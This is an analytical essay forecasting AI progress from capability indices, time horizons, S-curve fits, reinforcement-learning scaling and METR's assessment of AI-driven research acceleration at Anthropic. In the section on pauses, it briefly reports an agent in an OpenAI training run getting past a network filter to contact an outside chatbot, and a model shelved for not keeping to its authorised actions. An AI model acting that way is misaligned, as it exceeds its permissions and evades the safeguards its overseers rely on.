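On every measure except WeirdML, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. The best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test could not establish an exact growth rate.

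A single straight line worked best for WeirdML. Models on that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures are mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

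Two features of the study limit what it can show about the future. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, and Epoch AI did not allow the quadratic to bend downwards, so only the curves made of separate lines could have shown a slowdown. The winning curve also depends on hindsight, because it sorts AI models into two groups that nobody would have defined before reasoning models existed. Withholding data tests how well a curve follows an established pattern, but it can't reveal a pattern that has not begun. For example, a line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model in June 2024, rises by 3 points a year and predicts an ECI of 131.5 for December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7.

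### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

After that study, Epoch AI reported a straight-line trend in the ECI. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The two findings are compatible because progress sped up compared with the whole period since 2023, but largely in one step, and the pace has been fairly steady since then.

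In Epoch AI's table, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The distinction matters for a forecast because a curve that keeps bending upwards and a line with one break can look alike over the past and then separate. A quadratic that passes exactly through the scores of GPT-4, o1-mini and GPT-5 reaches 173 in September 2026, six points above Astra's actual score. The straight trend since September 2024 was off by two points at most. (A quadratic through three points is very sensitive to the points chosen, so this counts against that particular curve more than against acceleration in general.)

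OpenAI's own figures suggest the pace may have changed again. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year and close to the rate between GPT-5 and Astra on the public index.

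METR found a much larger change at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone are also consistent with scores jumping once with Mythos and otherwise rising at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation.

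The trend to extend therefore depends on what is being forecast. Internal models are better evidence of what a developer has built, but released models suit a forecast of what the public will be able to use. Anthropic's change of pace is also recent, and METR dated it after seeing the results, as it did when it placed the break in OpenAI's loss series in February 2026. If the faster pace continues, released models should eventually rise above the 14-point line too. Astra is two points above that line, but that difference is within the error of its score.

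### The S-curve fitted in early 2026

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and placed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its 2025 paper, but had put the inflection point far in the future.

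Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team measured error. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so each doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10.5 minutes instead of 5.5, and GPT-5 a horizon of 147 minutes instead of 137. The squared error in minutes is four times as large for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, but on a logarithmic scale the error for GPT-4 is about nine times as large as for GPT-5. Fitting in minutes therefore lets the newest few models determine the curve, and their horizons rose almost linearly over about a year.

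Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was designed to minimise a different measure of error. They also calculated both errors on the data they had used for fitting, and held out none for testing.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. If the curve passed close to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, two months after that point, its ceiling was below about four and a half hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR estimated its time horizon on the same suite at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on the paper and reached about 12 hours.

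Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model with a later plateau. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = c × base × (1 + d × reasoning)

Here c and d are constants, and models without reasoning have a reasoning term of zero. The researchers assume that each technology improves quickly at first and then levels off. If a new one takes off as the old one flattens, their product can look exponential for years. The researchers proved that it levels off after the last technology passes its inflection point. In their fit, base models passed that point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass it on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened afterwards.

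This version is harder to refute because it stayed close to METR's trend until the summer, but it still implies a rough ceiling. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about six hours by June 2026. Past their inflection points, neither S-curve could double again, so their product could grow less than fourfold, to under 25 hours. Astra's horizon in September, a working week, is well above that. The enlarged suite doesn't explain the gap, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only about a tenth.

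The specific forecasts therefore failed, but the argument did not depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues presented their models as a plausible alternative and wrote that progress would level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, leaving others to judge how likely that was. The strong growth of 2026 could mean that reasoning had more room to improve than they estimated or that something else began driving progress, and the horizons alone aren't enough to tell which.

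*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, keeps the S-curve with an inflection point in the past and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Ge and colleagues had recommended one such way in the first version, testing the curves on later data, and the 2026 results favoured continued exponential growth.

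### Alexander's criticism and the default of no change

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the paper as his main example of calling a plateau too early. He accepts that every exponential process must eventually slow down, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will happen. In his other examples, official forecasters repeatedly predicted that birth rates would stop falling and that solar power would stop growing, but both trends continued. These cases show that experts can make the same mistake for years, but he picked them because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a predicted plateau arrives on time.

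Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will turn is to understand the process behind it. When that isn't possible, he proposes Lindy's law as the default, under which a trend has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. In one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. Alexander counts about seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019, which gives a 7/9 chance of at least two more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

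This calculation depends on the choice of window as much as the projections do. Alexander measures from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's data show a change in September 2024. The trend that began then was two years old by September 2026, so the same formula gives a 50% chance of another change within the next two years. The formula doesn't indicate the direction of that change. Either a plateau or a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic would end the old trend.

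He also argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either explain the process behind it or accept the default. Ge and colleagues did offer an explanation, in which base models and reasoning are separate technologies and each eventually plateaus. But their dates for the plateaus are weakly supported, because they estimated them from the same 15 horizons rather than from independent evidence about how much further reasoning could improve.

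### Why the early data do not reveal the ceiling

The difficulty of reading a ceiling from an early trend follows from the mathematics of the S-curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes its growth as

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the quantity, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when A is small. The second term is the only difference from exponential growth. When A is 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would otherwise be, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower. A slowdown of 10% would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 145, which is a much smaller change than METR got by choosing a different window.

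The formula gives these values when applied to Opus 4.5's horizon, with k set so that the horizon would double every 130.8 days if there were no ceiling.

| Ceiling | Horizon in February 2026 | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 7.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 500 hours | 7.8 hours | 42 hours |
| none | 7.9 hours | 45 hours |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that no measurement in February could have told these cases apart. Even in December, a ceiling of 500 hours would be almost impossible to tell from no ceiling. A ceiling of 50 hours would be easier to detect by then, but the horizon would already be halfway to it.

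This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that there will be a plateau, and equally confident forecasts that there won't. An exponential fit METR's data well up to 2025, but that was consistent with a ceiling slightly above the models of that time and with one a thousand times higher. To narrow the range, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the series. In an epidemic, that would include the number of people who can still catch the disease. For AI, Alexander suggests starting with the projected growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress.

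## Checking whether the causes of past progress still hold

A trend lasts only as long as its causes. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so roughly 8 of the 14 came with reasoning models. If developers gained those 8 points through a one-time change, the pace should at some point fall back towards 6. If AI systems take over part of the research, the pace should rise. If developers stop training or don't release finished models, public scores will no longer show what they have built.

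### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the speed-up of 2024. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, offers this as one reading of the faster growth in METR's time horizons. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, but the dates match only loosely. Epoch AI estimated that the speed-up began in April 2024 in its own index, five months before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and in October in METR's time horizons. Either date could be off by several months because there are so few record-setting models before and after it.

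The argument for a slowdown starts from how little compute developers had used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, roughly the ratio of pretraining to post-training that Epoch AI estimated for the period before GPT-5. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten.

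| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely raises total training compute, and the second nearly doubles it. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, slightly more than frontier training compute grows in a year. After that, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the total.

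In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI expected compute for reinforcement learning to catch up with the rest of the training budget soon, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as training compute as a whole. OpenAI had indicated that o3 took about ten times as much training compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. At that pace, compute for reinforcement learning would grow a thousandfold in a year. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, its own chart showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. By mid-2025, then, at least one developer had little room left to increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than its total training compute.

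Toby Ord added a reason to think the remaining part would bring little improvement for the compute it used. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from late 2025, he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model think 100 times longer. A developer could make increases that large when reinforcement learning used almost none of the budget, but not once it used half. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

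The index gives fairly clear evidence that the 8 extra points a year continued into 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, just after Grok 4. If the extra points had disappeared then, the record would have reached about 156 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, and an error of a few points in its score can't explain the 11-point difference. Time horizons show no slowdown either. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first suggested a faster trend from only six data points, but its longer tasks of November 2026 still gave a doubling time of 3.6 months.

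The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 was therefore wrong, but the argument behind it may have been right. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, so gains from pretraining could have replaced fading gains from reinforcement learning without any visible change in the index. The months between Grok 4 and February would help to test this, because most of the new pretraining gains had not yet arrived. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 154 in November 2025, 4 points above GPT-5 after a little over three months, or about 14 points a year. That suggests no slowdown even then, but the evidence is weak because Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and Google may have improved its pretraining earlier than OpenAI did.

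Both measures are also weighted towards the automatically checked problems that developers use for reinforcement learning, so a slowdown that began in other kinds of work could take a long time to appear in either.

Ord's argument also applies to forecasts for 2027, though the cause of progress to check may be different. If pretraining provided much of the progress in 2026, the next forecast depends less on the share of reinforcement learning and more on whether OpenAI and others can repeat their pretraining gains.

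### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress in AI research had accelerated and how much of any acceleration AI itself had caused. METR published the public version of its findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

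METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and past figures on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also saw data on training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. They held about 15 interviews, which by agreement did not cover particularly sensitive subjects. Anthropic refused to share information in a few cases.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared AECI's growth before and after October 2025 and found the 1.9-fold increase described earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the models gained as much in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

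That figure had risen with each new batch of models. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to Zvi. The document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7x. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. According to the Indian Express, METR called these Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

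| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7x |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, under alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

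The figure of about 2x in the last row is a judgement that METR's team based on the index, interviews, surveys and evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project came to believe the figure, but some disagreement remained. It covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result. METR was less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader and vaguer work.

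METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have kept growing and contributed a great deal to progress, as long as it grew no faster than before. Steady growth in compute would not explain why progress sped up.

### What staff reports and code counts add

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff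 survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A company's pace of progress rises less than its employees' productivity because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and experimental compute, so that doubling either one multiplies the pace by the square root of two. A workforce 12 times as productive would then raise the pace about 3.5-fold, and raising it 1.7-fold would take a workforce about three times as productive. If progress depended less on labour, the same survey answer would imply a smaller speed-up.

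Code output can be measured without self-reports, but it is an imperfect measure of research output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate how much more each researcher got done. Kwa (2026) notes that research output didn't necessarily rise eightfold, since coding is only part of the job. People also write more code when it takes less effort. He still estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under each of the standard economic models he tried.

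His calculation assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. It thinks that other causes played a large role in the late-2025 speed-up and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% estimate therefore applies only to October 2026, rather than to the whole year since the break.

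Using this guess in a forecast requires converting it into an AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's research work alone raises the pace. If the total is 2x and the causes multiply, AI accounts for 2^0.8, or about 1.74x, and everything else for about 1.15x. If the causes add, AI alone raises the pace from 1 to 1.8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at 1.7x in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, run less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

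Uncertainty about the total acceleration matters more here than the choice of method. If AI's share is still 80% and the causes multiply, AI contributed about 1.2x if the total is 1.3x, and 2.4x if the total is 3x. The 80% share is also a guess. If AI caused half of a twofold acceleration, it contributed about 1.4x.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam reports this result in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because Anthropic could have hired more researchers, run more experiments or bought better data.

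Some spending fits both explanations. When a company pays to run coding agents, an economist can count the money as an input, while METR counts the agents' work as a contribution from AI. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because progress that depends on rapidly growing budgets slows when budget growth slows, whereas better research agents could raise output even on a fixed budget.

OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of the steep fall in its pretraining loss, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. This is compatible with METR's guess of 80% for Anthropic, because pretraining loss leaves out most of post-training, where AI may have helped more, and because OpenAI was explaining a whole year's results, while METR's figure applies to October. Still, the 80% is a guess about one company, and a forecaster should not apply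 it to the industry.

### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

A speedup caused by AI could keep growing, since better models do more research and produce better models, or progress could settle at a faster but steady pace. If the pace doubled and then stayed constant, progress would follow a steeper straight line, which requires a different forecast than a pace that keeps rising.

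The part of research that AI doesn't speed up limits this feedback. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run and the other half on coding and analysis. If AI does the coding and analysis twice as fast, the project takes 75% as long, so progress is 1.33 times as fast. If AI does them ten times as fast, progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding and analysis would only double the rate of progress. A company in this position would see large gains from its first capable agents and much smaller gains from later ones, unless the agents also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

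METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would be major bottlenecks over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Most of the gain from AI so far comes from assisting researchers rather than working alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, read METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If AI became able to do so, an estimate from 2026 could be much too low for 2027.

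METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently increased again and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than real-world impact. It might instead have overestimated the acceleration because it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, because it relied on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

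### What the redactions leave out

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own findings depended on it. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusted METR's honesty would want to see how METR chose among them.

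McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. These are reasonable motives for withholding a training recipe, but withholding it leaves forecasters with a number whose supporting evidence is mostly secret.

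The study did show how far a public statement can differ from a private estimate. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

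The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but Anthropic used a factor of two as a dividing line in its public statements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone forecasting from public statements alone would have concluded in August that the threshold was still ahead.

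### Why the public frontier can stay on a straight line

The ECI record rose by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, about as fast as before. If one of the leading developers doubled its pace in October 2025, the record might have been expected to rise faster soon afterwards, but both findings can be correct for several reasons.

The two measurements use different baselines. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and the company released no reasoning model in the first 11 months. Including a slow period lowers the average and makes later progress look faster by comparison. Similarly, 14.9 points a year on the public index looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration when compared with the average of 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This may partly explain why METR's estimate for all developers' models, 1.4x, is consistent with Epoch AI's straight line.

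Anthropic was also catching up. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index in June 2024 with a score of 130. OpenAI then moved ahead with its reasoning models, including o1, which scored about 143 that December. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 136 without extended thinking. Anthropic was back in front in June 2026 with Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Over the two years between its leading models, it gained about 16 points a year, not much more than the industry. Its gains were slow at first and faster later, as one would expect of a company that falls behind and recovers.

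A public record depends only on the best model at each date, so a follower can speed up without changing it. Suppose the leader is at 150 and gains 14 points a year, while a follower at 145 has just sped up from 10 points a year to 19. The follower will take a year to catch up, and until then the record will keep rising by 14 points a year.

Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record to catching up. Catching up can't explain progress after Anthropic reached the front, because it then had nobody to catch up with. This is why Models 2, 3 and 4 matter so much to METR's case.

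According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for why its 1.9x figure for Anthropic is higher than its 1.4x figure for all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Under the second explanation, Anthropic's acceleration would still hold, but other developers' benchmark gains would be a less reliable measure of ability.

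The delay before release can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's internal models used to improve by about 14 points a year and now improve by 19, but over the same year the company goes from releasing them two months after training to releasing them five months after. The public then sees only nine months of internal progress that year, or about 14 points. The released models stay on the old trend line while the company's best models move steadily further above it.

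### Pauses and shelved models

Delays of this kind became more common in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

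On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

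The two-week pause was too short to show in the index. At 14 points a year, the index rises about half a point in two weeks, and the error on a leading model's score is about three points either way. Cancelling GPT-6.1 had a larger effect on what OpenAI's customers could use. They waited 75 days after GPT-6 Astra for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the trend rate, the index would have risen about 3 points in that time, and time horizons would have grown by a factor of 1.6. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that gain GPT-6.1 would have provided in October.

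One company's pause has less effect on the industry's record, because a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 came out. Pauses affect the industry's record more when developers slow down at the same time for the same reason, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August.

OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's both concerned reinforcement learning, so they could delay a finished model's benchmark scores without changing its base model's pretraining loss. If the loss keeps falling while the public index flattens, a forecaster should check whether a delay in post-training explains the difference before concluding that better pretraining no longer produces better models.

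Public data can omit the models furthest above the trend, because an unusually capable model, particularly one that is good at hacking, is more likely to fail a safety review or stay inside the company. This matters more than random gaps would. In Anthropic's case, adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7x to 1.9x, which is consistent with this pattern. But developers also shelve weak models, and an outsider usually can't tell whether a missing model was strong or weak.

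When a company releases its backlog, the error reverses. If internal models improve by 14 points a year and the delay before release shrinks from five months to two during that year, the year's releases contain 15 months of progress, or 17.5 points. A curve fitted to those releases would show progress accelerating, even though internal models were still improving by 14 points a year.

Even the same model can be more capable inside a company. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, informally estimates that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. An outsider forecasting what a developer can do with its own models and computers therefore needs to add an estimate of how far the company is ahead of its public releases. For example, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and still hadn't released it when METR published its findings in November.

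## Turning a projected index into test scores and real work

It is hard to tell from an index value such as 167 whether a model can fix a bug or run an experiment. A forecaster has to convert the projected index into a score on a particular benchmark, then judge what that score implies for real work. Researchers have a standard method for predicting the benchmark score and have tested it on past data. They had almost nothing to test predictions about real work against until September 2026, when OpenAI and then Google began publishing figures on how often AI agents succeed at their researchers' tasks.

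### From a general score to a benchmark

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores for early 2026 from release dates alone. They worked in two steps. They fitted a straight line from release date to a general capability score, G, using only models that were the best of their time. Then they fitted a logistic curve from G to the benchmark, using all the models they had, on the assumption that frontier models follow the same curve as weaker ones:

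G = a × date + b

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(mG + n)))

Here a, b, m and n are constants estimated from past results. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve in the ECI, so a projected ECI can replace G. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.3. The three ECI forecasts for September 2026 discussed earlier, 159, 165 and 167, then give scores of 43%, 82% and 89%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 140, all three give more than 99%. An error in the index therefore matters most on benchmarks that models have half solved, which are usually the ones people want forecasts for.

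Pimpale and colleagues tried two candidates for the general score. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. As in chess, a model's rating rises more when it beats a stronger opponent. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. An earlier study found that PC-1 captures about 80% of that variation.

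Their six methods predicted benchmark scores from either release date or training compute, and did so directly, through Elo or through PC-1. They backtested all six on 38 models and six benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by date into four equal groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

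| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But there were few frontier models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 is weak evidence, and neither figure shows how large the error would be a year ahead.

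In a separate test, the researchers used each model's actual general score instead of a projected one. The typical error across all models was still 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo, so even a perfect forecast of the general score would typically leave a prediction for a single benchmark several points off.

They chose Elo for their real forecasts, although PC-1 had done slightly better, because almost every frontier model has an Elo rating and many lack the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. They also forecast from dates rather than training compute, because developers had stopped publishing compute figures.

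### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts covered three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in real software projects, Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning research. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals the level human experts reached.

For the first two, the researchers made one forecast for a simple harness and another for the best results anyone would publish. The simple harness had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62% in the best public one.

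| Benchmark | Simple harness, January 2026 | Best published, January 2026 | When a high score was expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide because the researchers had scores for only eight models on it, compared with 17 of their own scores on each of the other benchmarks.

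On SWE-bench Verified, the 87% forecast for the best published score was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points lower, which is well within the errors in the backtest. The forecast for a simple harness was much too low. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with only a command line and a file editor, though it may have allowed runs longer than 50 messages.

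Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both forecasts could be too low because most of their data came from before reasoning models. Only the forecast for the simple harness was too low, probably because training had taught the newer models to plan, test and retry by themselves, which elaborate harnesses had made earlier models do. A forecaster who assumes that a good harness will always add 29 points, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, will make the same mistake.

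SWE-bench Verified was faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

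At least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The forecast of 87% was above this ceiling, and Opus 4.5 was close to it. The researchers trusted the benchmark and assumed a ceiling of 100%, so their curve kept rising where scores would have levelled off without remembered answers. Some correct solutions may pass a faulty test, so 84% is approximate, but scores far above it are partly evidence that a model remembers the answers.

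### How often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks

OpenAI published two reports with the same main title about agents in its own research organisation. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in the agents' sessions with researchers had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

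The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines the rates in OpenAI's summary with two more from the same report, as given in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

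| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

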